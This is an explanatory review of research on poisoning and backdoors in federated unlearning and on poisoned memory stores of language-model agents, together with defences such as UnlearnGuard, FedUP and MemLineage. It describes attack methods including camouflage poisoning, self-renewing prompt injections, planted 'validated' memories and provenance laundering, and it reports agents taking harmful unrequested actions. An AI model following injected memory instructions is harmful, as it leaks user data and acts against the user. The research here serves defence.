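In the main test, 100 clients trained a digit classifier on MNIST, and 20 of them tried to ruin its accuracy. After the server removed those 20, 16 of the remaining 80 used BadUnlearn. The table gives the test error for three ways of combining the clients' updates.

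| Combining rule | Poisoned model | FedRecover | UnlearnGuard, distance | UnlearnGuard, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Median | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

FedRecover left the results almost unchanged. The attack worked nearly as well when the malicious clients didn't know the combining rule. With ordinary averaging, BadUnlearn also restored a backdoor to 98% success after FedRecover, compared with 1% or less after UnlearnGuard. The backdoor's success rate stayed below 4% with the median and the trimmed mean, but this is little evidence of FedRecover's resistance, because the backdoor had never worked under those two rules.

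UnlearnGuard has the same error bound as FedRecover, which assumes that the server has already detected every malicious client. The bound therefore doesn't cover BadUnlearn, and the evidence for the defence comes from experiments on one small dataset. The filter also checks only the server's estimates, not the exact updates that clients send on request. It probably works because the hidden attackers behaved honestly during training, so estimates based on their records reflect that honest behaviour. An attacker who could make the server reject many estimates would get more chances to send a harmful update. However, in tests with attackers who knew the filtering rule, the error stayed between 0.05 and 0.16.

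### Making removal expensive

An attacker can also target how much computation removal takes. In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2021) attacked a removal method that is formally guaranteed to produce a model statistically hard to distinguish from a retrained one. The method handles most erasure requests with a quick approximate correction and keeps a running upper bound on the total error. When that bound passes a threshold, the method retrains from scratch and resets the bound.

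Marchant and colleagues made small changes to training examples so that removing them would raise the error limit as much as possible. With a classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 8s, the system could normally process 132 removal requests before it had to retrain, but only about 8 when the attacker asked it to erase the altered examples one at a time. Accuracy before the requests was the same as without the attack, so it would not have revealed the attack. An attacker who had similar data but no access to the actual training set did just as well.

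Earlier work had found that retraining takes about 1,000 times as long as a quick correction. At that ratio, the average request takes as long as 8.5 corrections without the attack and about 110 with it, a thirteenfold increase. In some settings, the first malicious request forced the system to retrain.

These experiments used linear models, for which formal guarantees are available. Making the model less sensitive to individual examples helps. Stronger regularisation, which keeps the weights small, let the system process 512 malicious requests before retraining, but lowered accuracy by about three percentage points. Filtering out highly influential examples is less promising, since some honest examples are highly influential too.

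The attack is also less serious when an operator removes everything from an exposed malicious contributor at once, because the worst outcome is then a single retraining. Romandini and colleagues similarly group removals to defend against attackers who try to trigger them repeatedly. Their server waits a minimum number of rounds, for example ten, between removals and then removes the influence of all newly detected clients together. The drawback is that a detected client's influence can stay in the model during the wait.

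### Deletions that set off an attack

*Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack in which deletion causes the harm, whereas in most attacks deletion is at worst ineffective. The attacker contributes two sets of training examples, a poison set that makes the model misclassify one chosen image and a camouflage set that cancels this effect. A model trained on both behaves normally. The attacker later asks for the camouflage set to be deleted, and the resulting model misclassifies the image.

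The simplest version shows how examples can cancel each other. Suppose a classifier gives each input $x$ a score $f(x)$, labels are $+1$ or $-1$, and the loss is $-y f(x)$. For every poisoned example $(x, y)$, the attacker adds a copy with the opposite label, $(x, -y)$. The two losses sum to

$$-y f(x) + y f(x) = 0$$

whatever the weights are, so the pair has no effect on training. Deleting the copy leaves the poison to act alone. Identical images with opposite labels are easy to spot, so Di and colleagues also developed a version with correctly labelled images that carry barely visible changes. They adjust the camouflage images until training on them pushes the model towards the right answer for the chosen image.

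On CIFAR-10, Di and colleagues used poison and camouflage sets that were each 0.6% of the size of the clean data. In trials where the poison worked, the camouflage hid it at least 70% of the time on four types of network and about 30% of the time on two others. An attacker can improve these odds by testing several attempts beforehand and submitting only one that works. If one attempt in five succeeds, ten attempts give almost a 90% chance of at least one success. Di and colleagues suggest that someone could time the deletion so that a content filter passes a damaging image of a politician just before an election.

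The attack works even when the operator retrains from scratch, because the remaining data are still poisoned. The same could happen in a federated system if one client supplied the camouflage and another the poison, and the attacker let the operator catch the client with the camouflage. Di and colleagues didn't test that arrangement, and their attack also requires access to the model's gradients. Removing both sets together is safe, so it makes sense to look for accomplices before removing a client and to test the model again afterwards. That test may still miss the attack unless it includes the image the attacker chose.

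### The objection to keeping every client's history

FedRecover and UnlearnGuard need a record of every client's updates from all of training. Mora, Valerio and colleagues (2024) object to such records on three grounds in *FedQUIT*. Linking a history of updates to a particular client weakens the privacy that federated learning is supposed to provide. It also conflicts with the principle that updates are ephemeral, meaning the server discards them after use. Finally, storage may become impractical with very many clients, many rounds and several models in training at once.

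Cao and colleagues had conceded the risk of a break-in, which is serious because an intruder could use stolen updates to reconstruct clients' private data. Most ways of detecting a malicious client already require the server to see individual updates, but discarding them soon afterwards still limits how much an intruder could take.

Mora and colleagues' own method, FedQUIT, stores no updates. The departing client trains the global model on its own data to imitate the model's existing answers, except that it lowers the score for the labelled class to the lowest score of any class. The model becomes less confident about that client's examples but keeps what it has learned about how the other classes relate. This takes one round, and then the other clients continue training. Like Halimi and colleagues' method, FedQUIT depends on the departing client's cooperation.

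### FedUP and FAUN: removal with a short history

Two recent methods avoid both the long history and the attacker's cooperation. FedUP, by Romandini and colleagues, uses only the models that clients sent in the most recent round:

1. The server averages the malicious clients' models and, separately, the honest clients' models.
2. For every weight, it squares the difference between the two averages and multiplies the result by the size of that weight in the global model. The highest scores go to large weights on which the two groups disagree.
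3. It takes the honest average and sets the highest-scoring weights in each main layer to zero, typically 3 to 12% of them.
4. The honest clients train the model for a few more rounds to restore its accuracy.

Romandini and colleagues tested FedUP on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 5 to 20 clients, of which 30 to 45% were malicious. The backdoor's success rate fell from 73–93% to 2–5%, close to the 1–4% seen in retrained models. Accuracy on normal images fell by at most two percentage points. Recovery took one to three rounds, compared with 23 to 56 for retraining. In a separate test with ten honest clients, FedUP needed 2.7 MB of storage and FedEraser needed 54 MB.

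Mistakenly removing an honest client did little harm. Overall accuracy returned to within a point or two after two to five rounds, and the model still classified 80 to 86% of that client's own data correctly.

FedUP's main weakness is that a single round may not show what an attacker changed. In every test, the attackers were still active when the server removed them. If an attacker planted a backdoor and then behaved honestly for a while before being exposed, its latest model might differ little from other clients' models. An intermittent attack like the one on the surveillance model could cause the same problem. FedUP also prioritizes large weights, while attacks such as Neurotoxin use weights that honest clients seldom change, and the experiments included only a simple white-square trigger. The reported results use the best pruning percentage for each case. An operator would have to estimate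 that percentage, although Romandini and colleagues found that small errors in it made little difference.

FAUN, from Zhao and colleagues' 2026 paper *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, uses a slightly longer history. It averages each malicious client's updates from about the last ten rounds to estimate the direction in which that client was pushing the model. The server then searches for a small addition to this average that would do the most damage on a small set of clean data, which is meant to capture harmful effects that the recent updates show only partly. For ten rounds, the server subtracts the average and its addition from the model while the honest clients continue training. The honest clients then train normally for another 40 rounds.

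| Data | Backdoor success before | After FAUN | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.8% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.2% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| AG News, short news texts | 44.2% | 2.7% | 0.7% |

Accuracy on normal inputs was within half a percentage point of retraining in all three cases. On MNIST, FAUN took 124 seconds and retraining took 406. FedEraser (490 seconds) and FedRecover (744 seconds) were both slower than retraining, although FedRecover is designed to reduce work for the clients, not the server.

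The comparison somewhat favors FAUN, because FAUN ran for 50 rounds and retraining ran for 200. At the same speed per round, 50 rounds of retraining would have taken about 102 seconds, less than FAUN took. Zhao and colleagues don't report how accurate the retrained model was after 50 rounds, and on a dataset as easy as MNIST it may already have been nearly as good. The published formula also has a problem with its sign, which is worth checking before implementing FAUN. It defines updates as gradients, which the server normally subtracts, so subtracting the malicious ones again would repeat the attack instead of reversing it.

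FAUN needs less storage than FedRecover, but more than its description suggests. The server doesn't know whose updates it will need until somebody identifies the attackers, so it has to store every client's updates from the last ten rounds. The server also needs its own clean data, as it does for distillation. Like FedUP, FAUN assumes that the attackers' recent behaviour resembles their earlier behaviour.

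### Tests on larger models

Most of these experiments used models that are very small by current standards. Marchant and colleagues attacked logistic regression, and the BadUnlearn tests used a digit classifier with four main layers. The largest network in the FedUP and FAUN tests was ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights. The largest model in Pawelczyk and colleagues' study was a GPT-2 with 355 million weights, which classified film reviews as positive or negative.

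Larger models take more compute to retrain, which makes removal methods that need less compute more valuable, but their stored histories are also larger. It is uncertain whether the removal mechanisms would still work at that scale. SSD assumes that a backdoor is concentrated in a few unusual weights, and FedUP assumes that honest clients can, within a few rounds, restore whatever the server deletes. Either assumption may fail for a large language model that several organisations have trained together on different material.

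*FIRM* (2026) extends federated unlearning to language models with up to 8 billion weights. In a single round, some clients send changes that make the model forget certain material, others send summaries of what it should retain, and the server merges the two. The tests measured how well the models forgot chosen knowledge, such as hazardous technical information, and how much general ability they lost. This differs from removing a backdoor, whose trigger the tester may not know. FIRM also depends on honest reports from clients, and whether it can resist poisoned changes or manipulated summaries is still an open question.

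## 2023 to 2026: Poisoned lessons that persist as text and produce further lessons

A backdoor in a federated model can fade because honest clients keep changing the weights it depends on, but a lesson stored as text doesn't fade in this way. When an honest agent learns something new about staging migrations, the store saves it as a separate entry and leaves *m* unchanged. An agent that retrieves *m* a year later still gets the instruction that the staging database needs no backup.

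*StateWise* (2026) reports experiments in which one memory record was wrong while the other records, the task and the starting files stayed the same. The wrong record substantially worsened the agents' work and led them to take unsafe actions. Removing it reduced the harm but left the agents without information they needed.

Adding honest lessons can make an agent less likely to receive a bad one. If a topic has ten lessons, one of them bad, an agent that receives eight at random has an 80% chance of getting the bad one. After other agents add 150 honest lessons, the chance falls to 5%. But most stores retrieve the lessons that best match the task, and a bad lesson that matches well can stay near the top however many others there are. Recovery also depends on what agents write after reading the bad lesson.

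### Stores that never delete anything

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a store can correct itself if agents only add to it. Each store began with ten records of one figure for an invented company. In the main test, nine of the ten gave a wrong value with one digit changed. At each of 150 steps, a language model received eight randomly chosen records, answered a plain question about the figure and added its answer to the store. There was no further interference.

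In 220 runs with five fairly small models, 173 stores ended up mostly false, 39 mostly true, and eight in between. Two runs with Gemma 3 27B show how early runs could diverge. In both, seven of the first eight records the model read were false. In one run, the model gave the true figure anyway, and only 6.9% of the final store was false. In the other, it repeated the false figure, and only one of the 160 records in the final store was true.

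The models had no other source for the figure, so believing most of the records was reasonable. Prior knowledge helped somewhat when Chen and colleagues asked about the capitals of real places instead. When all eight records gave a wrong capital, models repeated it 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best. Lessons about a company's own systems are probably more like the invented figure, since a model has little prior knowledge to check them against.

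Stores that started with mostly correct records could also end up mostly false. In tests with one model, this happened to half of 20 stores when only one of the ten original records was wrong. In tests with larger models, 85% of stores ended up mostly false, including all 20 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The arithmetic of adding records explains why early corrections are worth more. If a store has $n$ records, a share $f$ of them false, and the model writes a false one with probability $\gamma$, the expected change in the false share is

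$$\frac{\gamma - f}{n+1}$$

Adding one true record to ten, nine of them false, lowers the false share from 90% to about 82%, but adding one to 150 records with the same mix lowers it only to 89.4%. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of timing by giving stores 15 true answers at different points. When these came first, 20% of the stores ended up mostly false, compared with 33% when they were evenly spaced, 40% when they came last and 47% when there were none. These percentages come from only 15 runs each, but the four conditions ranked the same in a repeat with 220. An operator who discovers a bad lesson months later therefore can't expect much from adding a few correct ones.

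As a safeguard, the researchers admitted a new record only if it agreed with the majority. This did no harm when most of the store was true, but when most of it was false, the rule rejected corrections and the false share rose to about 99%. Labels showing where a record came from had no effect unless they also indicated whether the record was likely to be true.

These results depend on random retrieval. When the store returned the records most similar to the question, it kept returning the same eight, so new answers had little chance to influence later ones. With one false record in ten at the start, the share of stores that ended up mostly false fell from 53% under random retrieval to 3%. When nine in ten records were false at the start, every store ended up mostly false. Similarity search couldn't favour true records because the question contained no clue to the right figure.

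Random retrieval also makes a single test unreliable. In stores that were at least half false, the chance of getting the right answer at least once in eight tries was 38 percentage points higher than on one try. These stores still held true records among the false ones, so one correct answer is weak evidence that a store is clean.

### Overwriting and expiry

A store that overwrites or deletes entries can behave differently, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their limits no longer hold there. *RoMeRL* (2026) analyses an agent memory with a fixed number of values that later updates can change. Suppose each update corrects a wrong value with probability at least $\lambda$. The value then stays wrong for at most $1/\lambda$ updates on average, or 20 if $\lambda$ is 5%. If a correct value also turns wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the long-run share of wrong values is at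 most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \lambda}$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, that is about 17%. The memory never becomes entirely clean, but no single error is likely to last indefinitely.

This only works if updates correct errors at some minimum rate. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent in a simulated house whose memory placed it in the wrong room and recorded an empty metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The next rewrite corrected the room but kept the claim about the pot, although the agent's observations contradicted both. The agent saw the empty pot several more times before the claim became vague and finally disappeared from the memory. Meanwhile, the error about the room came back.

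Stores can also check entries after agents reuse them. *Darwinian Memory* (2026) models a store that deletes an entry if this check detects an error. Flawed entries keep arriving and the check misses some, so the store settles at a steady mix of good and flawed entries. The check can catch an entry only after it fails visibly. Lesson *m* might not fail for a long time, because most migrations succeed and nobody needs the backup.

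Expiry works against an attack that doesn't renew itself. In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page. These instructions usually disappear when the session ends, unless the agent saves them. In *Zombie Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues tested injected instructions in a memory that holds only the most recent text. Ordinary injected instructions dropped out as new text arrived. Their own attack told the agent to revisit the attacker's page before doing anything else, which put a fresh copy of the instruction into memory each time. The instruction was still there after more than 20 rounds of unrelated tasks.

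Blocking the page would stop this form of renewal, but it wouldn't remove copies from a memory that keeps everything and searches it. Yang and colleagues attacked such a memory by wrapping the instruction in sentences on many common topics. Their attack left about 240 copies in a database of 3,000 entries, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. Searches for unrelated tasks returned 50 entries, of which about 23 were malicious. They warn that a single exposure can lead to lasting compromise, but their test lured the agent to malicious material in 300 rounds, so it is weak evidence of what one visit would do.

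Summarising removed many of the injected instructions. The attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent kept its raw history, but 15% of the time or less when a model condensed the history into reflections or advice. Yang and colleagues don't consider that safe, because an instruction that gets through can become a permanent rule.

### How one bad lesson leads to another

A bad lesson can spread even if nobody copies its text. Suppose an honest agent has the bad lesson *m* in its prompt and runs a staging migration without a backup. The migration succeeds, and the log shows only the commands and a good result. A model that later reads the log may write a new lesson that lists four steps for staging migrations, none of them a backup. The new lesson contains no wording from *m*, and the model may never have seen *m*.

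Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They looked for it in stores without an attacker, flagging a lesson as harmful if tasks that used it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than other tasks. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons descended from a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged, by as much as 55 percentage points. But difficult tasks could cause the same pattern, since they would lower the success rates of both the older lesson and the newer one. The paper also doesn't report how many lessons were in each group. Its results are consistent with errors spreading this way but don't establish that they do.

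A second experiment gives better evidence that saved lessons can do harm. Agents wrote guidance for each task from logs of earlier tasks, then either saved the guidance for reuse or discarded it. Agents that discarded it had a higher success rate in all four comparisons. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, Llama 4 Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it saved it. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the difference was much smaller, 96.0% compared with 92.7%. Agents that discard guidance still keep the logs, so an error can still pass from one session to another through them.

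Removing lessons with poor records was less successful. Wang and colleagues adapted a method called AutoRefine, which regularly deletes the lowest-scoring 20% of its established lessons. It beat a store without such maintenance in one of six settings, tied in one and did worse in four. The method also retrieves and writes lessons differently, so the deletions may not have caused the worse results.

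An attacker can exploit the same cycle by supplying false successes. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) attacks an agent that saves tasks it judged successful and imitates them when a similar task comes up. The attacker provides an ordinary-looking README, a file that explains a software project, containing code that the agent runs. This code builds a memory store of harmless examples and some harmful ones, which it labels as safe and validated. A harmful example might show an agent skipping checks on its data. When a user later makes an innocent request for a similar task, the agent retrieves the harmful example and follows it. If the agent judges the result a success, it saves its own version as another example.

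A few harmful examples can be enough. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), who studied a related attack, cite a harmful retrieval rate of about 48% for MemoryGraft when about 10 of 110 records were poisoned. MemoryGraft worked on GPT-4o in the MetaGPT agent framework, but it needs an agent that will run code it finds in documents and a memory that doesn't record where entries came from.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, identifies four channels through which agents write to memory and nine weaknesses that let attackers use them, some in the models and others in their instructions or the surrounding software. On the study's benchmark, MPBench, agents that wrote and retrieved memories more readily were easier to exploit. This is a problem for shared lesson stores, which are useful because agents write to them and read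 from them often. Existing defences against prompt injection didn't cover these attacks.

### When consolidation hides the source

Consolidation can make a bad entry look more trustworthy than its source. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, give the example of a web page that tells an agent to resume a workflow whenever it sets up a monitor. A model condenses the session and records this as the user's own workflow, in an entry that contains no suspicious command and doesn't mention the web page. In a later task, the agent takes the entry for an established habit of the user and acts on it.

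To measure this, the researchers gave agents two tasks. In the first, an agent read material from an attacker and a model condensed it into memory. In the second, the agent retrieved that memory and could take a harmful action the user had not requested, such as making a payment or deleting a file. The attack succeeded if the agent took the action.

One synthetic set of cases had 30 attacks and 12 legitimate actions, with memories written by Qwen2.5-14B. Another used 726 logs of agents working on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, and 629 of the logs contained attacks. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the share of legitimate actions that the defence blocked.

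| Defence | Synthetic cases | Cases from agent logs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Filter for risky content | 20.0% / 50.0% | 51.8% / 22.7% |
| Permission check without source records | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Full firewall | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The content filter checked for things like web addresses, payment terms and words about deletion. It missed about half the attacks in the cases from logs, and legitimate memories contain such words too. A separate filter for typical injection phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, made no difference on the synthetic cases because those phrases were gone by the time it checked the memory.

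Memories could be corrupted even when attacks rarely succeeded. In AgentDojo cases where the smaller Qwen2.5-3B wrote the memories, agents took the harmful action only 8.3% of the time, but 99.0% of the memories presented the attacker's material as the user's history or as an approved procedure. An operator who tested only the agents' actions would have missed nearly all of these memories, any of which could become the source of another lesson.

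### A firewall that keeps the source separate

Xu and colleagues propose a firewall that stores the source of each memory outside its text, where the model that condenses the memory can't change it. It works in three steps:

1. When the agent saves a memory, the platform records which channel the information came from and ranks its authority. From lowest to highest, the ranks are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system.
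2. When the agent proposes an action, the firewall finds the memories that support it, using identifiers such as a file name, account or web address. If the match is unclear, it counts every candidate.
3. It compares the lowest authority among those memories with the minimum for that kind of action. Reading needs only external authority, and opening a saved workflow needs user history. Sending, deleting, paying or changing a password needs the user's recorded confirmation.

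The central rule is that consolidation can't raise authority. If a claim $q$ in a memory rests on sources $o_1, \dots, o_n$, then

$$\text{authority}(q) \le \min_i \text{authority}(o_i)$$

Only a separate event that the platform records, such as the user confirming that particular action, can raise it. A page's claim that the user has already agreed has no effect, because the firewall doesn't read the text to decide.

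The separation matters because having the model mention the source in the memory text, without any check on actions, did not stop attacks. On the synthetic cases with Qwen2.5-3B, attacks succeeded 96.7% of the time with those mentions and 86.7% without them. Filtering the text for signs of its source after ordinary consolidation had no effect, because the signs had already disappeared.

The zeros in the table are less impressive than they look, because every legitimate high-risk action in the tests came with a recorded confirmation and none of the attacks did. A firewall that demands confirmation should separate them perfectly. In the harder tests, some records were missing or false. With 20% of the source records missing, no attack succeeded, but the agents could complete only 81.4% of legitimate actions. With 10% of confirmations forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, and with 10% of actions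 labelled as less risky than they were, 11.2% succeeded.

The firewall also controls what agents do with a bad memory without repairing the memory. It allows script *c* to run, for example, because the user asks for the migration and confirms it. The harm comes from a missing backup command, so a check on proposed actions has nothing to block. Xu and colleagues didn't test memory shared between users, where the platform would also have to decide how much authority one person's lesson has in another person's session.

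### Blaming the model for a bad entry

An operator may see the damage without suspecting the store. Ahad and colleagues call this the Misattribution Gap. They built a reporting system in which one agent collected data, a second analysed it and a third wrote the report, with all three sharing a document store. An attacker uploaded a document that looked like company policy. The agents found it, treated it as policy and followed it, including customer or patient identifiers in their reports, contrary to data-protection rules.

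The researchers prepared 70 such documents. AprielGuard, a safety classifier trained to recognise memory poisoning, checked them on upload and on retrieval, and then checked the finished reports. It raised no alarm in 508 checks. The paper's abstract gives the number as 510 and reports no alarms from any of the four classifiers tested, but in the detailed results two general-purpose classifiers flagged 20% and 30% of the finished reports, respectively, and one of them also flagged 14% of the documents on upload.

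In tests of 14 of the more effective documents with four models, the share of requests handled without a violation fell to 19.3% of its starting level within five sessions and was still at that level after 20. The system saved each session's reports to the shared store, so the agents' own violations could reinforce the document.

Ahad and colleagues tested what an investigator would conclude by applying three existing methods for tracing agent failures to 64 laboratory cases in which a planted document had caused harm. One method attributed the harm to the model in all 64 cases, another attributed it to the model in half and the memory in half, and the third classified every case as ambiguous. The abstract mentions only the first result, so it overstates how consistently the methods attributed the harm to the model.

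If the operator misdiagnoses the problem and retrains the model, the document stays in the store and the new model reads it too. The violations resume, and the operator may conclude that the retraining wasn't thorough enough. In a shared store, every agent that reads the document in the meantime can write it into further lessons.

Ahad and colleagues argue that this confusion is unavoidable when investigators look only at session logs, because a badly trained model with a clean memory could produce the same logs. Their own results suggest that logs can still help. For 59 of 65 planted documents, the agent's written reasoning cited the document as its authority, so a careful reader could start by checking that document.

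Running the system again without the suspected entry is a more direct test. Ahad and colleagues removed documents one at a time, starting with those that agents retrieved most often, and checked whether the violation stopped. This identified the planted document in 21 of the 24 cases where the violation could be reproduced, with no false alarms in 14 harmless cases. In the other three, the model kept including patient identifiers after the document was removed. The researchers attribute this to that model's tendency to pick up clinical terms from earlier reports in the store.

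Removing one document at a time may also fail once a lesson has produced others. If *m* and *a* both tell agents to skip the backup, removing either one leaves the other in place, so neither looks like the cause.

### Cases outside the laboratory

Companies already try to plant entries in the memories of AI assistants. Ahad and colleagues cite a February 2026 report in which Microsoft's Defender security team identified 31 companies in 14 industries doing this over 60 days. MITRE, which catalogues attack techniques, lists memory poisoning as a separate technique. Ahad and colleagues later describe the 31 companies as victims caught in a cycle of retraining, although they had earlier identified them as the ones doing the poisoning. The count doesn't show how many assistants saved the entries or acted on them.

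Ahad and colleagues mention two further cases. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let injected instructions past Copilot's filters, but only within a single session. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, confirmed that injected instructions could persist in agents on Amazon's Bedrock service. As Ahad and colleagues describe them, none of these cases involved tracing a planted entry into the lessons that other agents derived from it.

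## 2026: Recording which lessons came from which

When a language model writes a new lesson, its prompt may contain a dozen earlier ones, and nothing in the output shows which of them influenced the new one. Tracing *m* to *a*, *b* and *c* therefore requires deciding, each time a lesson is written, which earlier lessons count as its parents. In 2026 several researchers built systems that record each lesson's parents while the agents work, before anyone knows that a contributor is malicious.

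### Two rules for drawing edges

A system can link a new lesson to every entry the agent had retrieved when writing it, or only to the entries that influenced it. The second option requires a judge, usually a second language model. Suppose agents write seven lessons after *m* enters the store. The judge scores each entry's influence on a lesson from 0 to 1, and the system records a link if the score is above 0.5.

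| New lesson | Earlier lesson in the prompt | Judge's score | Passes on the missing backup? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, skip the backup and run the scripts in order | *m* | 0.9 | yes |
| *b*, guide to staging migrations | *a* | 0.8 | yes |
| *c*, migration script | *b* | 0.3 | yes |
| *e*, port number of the staging database | *m* | 0.1 | no |
| *f*, how to name migration scripts | *a* | 0.2 | no |
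| *g*, whom to tell before a restart | *b* | 0.1 | no |
| *h*, firewall setting for that port | *e* | 0.9 | no |

If every retrieved entry is linked, an operator who starts from *m* marks all seven lessons, and four of them are false alarms. Lesson *h* is one of the four, even though its writer never saw *m*, *a*, *b* or *c*. With the judge, the operator marks only *a* and *b*, which avoids false alarms but misses *c*, the script that acts on the database. The score for *c* could be this low if the agent's prompt also included an older migration script that *c* resembled much more closely.

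In database provenance terms, linking everything records which lessons are reachable from *m*, while the judge estimates which ones depend on it.

False alarms also produce more false alarms. If 5% of a store is marked and each writer's prompt contains eight randomly chosen entries, the chance that at least one entry in a prompt is marked is $1 - 0.95^8$, or about 34%. Once 20% of the store is marked, the chance is 83%. Similarity search would slow the spread, because lessons about staging come up mostly in tasks about staging, but a busy topic could still end up almost entirely marked.

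In *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), each memory that an agent writes from a message inherits the identifiers of all the memories the agent retrieved and all the sources it could see. To reduce the harm from false alarms, the system keeps a memory with a bad ancestor but lowers its trust score, so it ranks lower in later searches. The memory may still support a low-risk answer, but the system blocks any high-risk action that relies on it.

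On 2,700 synthetic tasks, MAP-Graph succeeded 95.0% of the time but made exactly the right decision only 72.7% of the time. On tasks that weren't harmless, any safe intervention counted as a success. The system emptied its memory after every task, so the tests can't show how many memories would be marked after months of use.

### Signatures and lineage in MemLineage

In *Memlineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) designed a memory store that can use either rule. It combines the edges with two older security techniques, digital signatures and a tamper-evident log.

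Whoever writes an entry signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the entry and that its content hasn't changed since. The signature also covers the trust level, the list of parent entries and the weight of each edge, so nobody can change those unnoticed. When an agent retrieves an entry, the store drops it if the signature doesn't match a registered writer.

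Lineage records what the writer of an entry drew on, in addition to the writer's identity, which the signature shows. In the staging example, M's signature on *m* is valid, so once somebody exposes M, the operator can use signatures to find everything M wrote and get a full list of roots. But honest agents signed *a*, *b* and *c*, and only the parent lists connect those lessons to *m*.

The log follows a design that browsers and certificate authorities use for public records of website certificates. It computes a short fingerprint of each entry, then repeatedly combines the fingerprints in pairs until one value remains. Changing any old entry would change that final value, so anyone who kept a copy of the value could detect the change. To delete an entry, the operator adds a signed marker giving the reason, and the original fingerprint stays in the log, so an attacker can't quietly delete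 an entry to break the trail.

MemLineage can assign edge weights in three ways:

- **Coarse:** every entry that the agent retrieved gets a weight of 1.
- **Judge:** a second language model scores from 0 to 1 how much each entry influenced the new one.
- **Attention:** the system adds up how strongly the writing model attended to each entry. This requires access to the model's internals, and Ouyang and Hou haven't yet tested it.

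The judge is open to attack because it has to read the suspicious entries, and one of them could contain an instruction to give a low score. Ouyang and Hou pass the entries to the judge as quoted data, cut each to 2,000 characters and instruct the judge to treat them only as material to score. They acknowledge that some risk remains.

### How distrust travels along the edges

Each entry has a trust level from 0 to 3, and higher numbers mean less trust. Level 0 is trusted, 1 derives from trusted entries, 2 derives from untrusted ones, and 3 comes from outside, for example from a web page. A derived entry $c$ gets its level from its parents $p$:

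$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p}\; \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau] \cdot \text{trust}(p)$$

Here $w(p,c)$ is the weight of the edge, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the operator chooses. The bracket is 1 if the weight exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The new entry therefore takes the worst level among its strongly linked parents, no matter how many of the others are trusted.

Suppose *m* has level 3, and the judge gives the scores in the table above. With $\tau = 0.5$, *a* and *b* also get level 3. The edge from *b* to *c* is too weak to count, so *c* gets level 0 and looks completely trustworthy. With $\tau = 0.2$, all three get level 3. A lower threshold is therefore safer, although it marks more harmless lessons.

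When no parent exceeds the threshold, the entry counts as trusted, so an entry whose origins nobody recorded gets the best possible label. Ouyang and Hou call this default conservative because it doesn't assign an entry a bad ancestor without evidence, but it is permissive for a system meant to stop attacks. An operator can reverse the default and accept more false alarms.

Ouyang and Hou prove that if every edge on a path exceeds $\tau$ and the path starts from an entry at level 2 or 3, the entry at the end will also be at level 2 or 3. At each edge, the child's level is a maximum that includes the parent's level, so it can't be lower. The theorem doesn't establish that the weights are right, and the guarantee can fail if a single edge is missing or underestimated.

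Long chains give a judge more chances to make that mistake. Ouyang and Hou consider a judge whose scores fall by 30% at each step:

$$w_k = 0.9 \times 0.7^{\,k-1}$$

The first five scores are 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.5, the untrusted label disappears at the third step, and with 0.3 it disappears at the fifth. An operator who tested only single steps might choose a threshold that loses the label on longer chains. With coarse weights, any threshold below 1 keeps the label on chains of any length.

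Even the coarse rule needs a complete list of what the agent read. MemLineage's automatic linking takes the results of the agent's most recent search as the candidate parents for its next write. If an agent retrieves *m*, searches for something else and then writes a lesson, that lesson could have no edge to *m* unless the calling program names *m* as a parent.

### What a scripted test can establish

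The main tests ran a fixed sequence of entries and queries without a live model. In the first attack, an outsider planted an entry without a registered signature. In the second, the planted entry carried the agent's own signature. In the third, the agent itself summarised outside material and signed the summary. A success rate of 1 means the scripted attack ended in a harmful action.

| Defence | Unregistered entry | Entry with a valid signature | Agent's own summary |
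|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Signatures and log only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| MemLineage with coarse weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As one would expect, signatures alone stopped only the outsider. Ouyang and Hou repeated the tests 1,000 times with identical results, but the script has no randomness, so the repeats confirm only that the program is reproducible and add no evidence about other attacks. The figures show that the software follows its rule when the edges are correct. They don't measure how well a judge assigns weights, because the script supplied the judge's scores.

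The live tests used a workflow in which the model summarised an outside document and used the summary in a later session. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials (25%) and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10 (20%). With MemLineage, neither model did. Because there were so few trials, the true rates under MemLineage could still be as high as 16% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 28% for GPT-5.4-mini.

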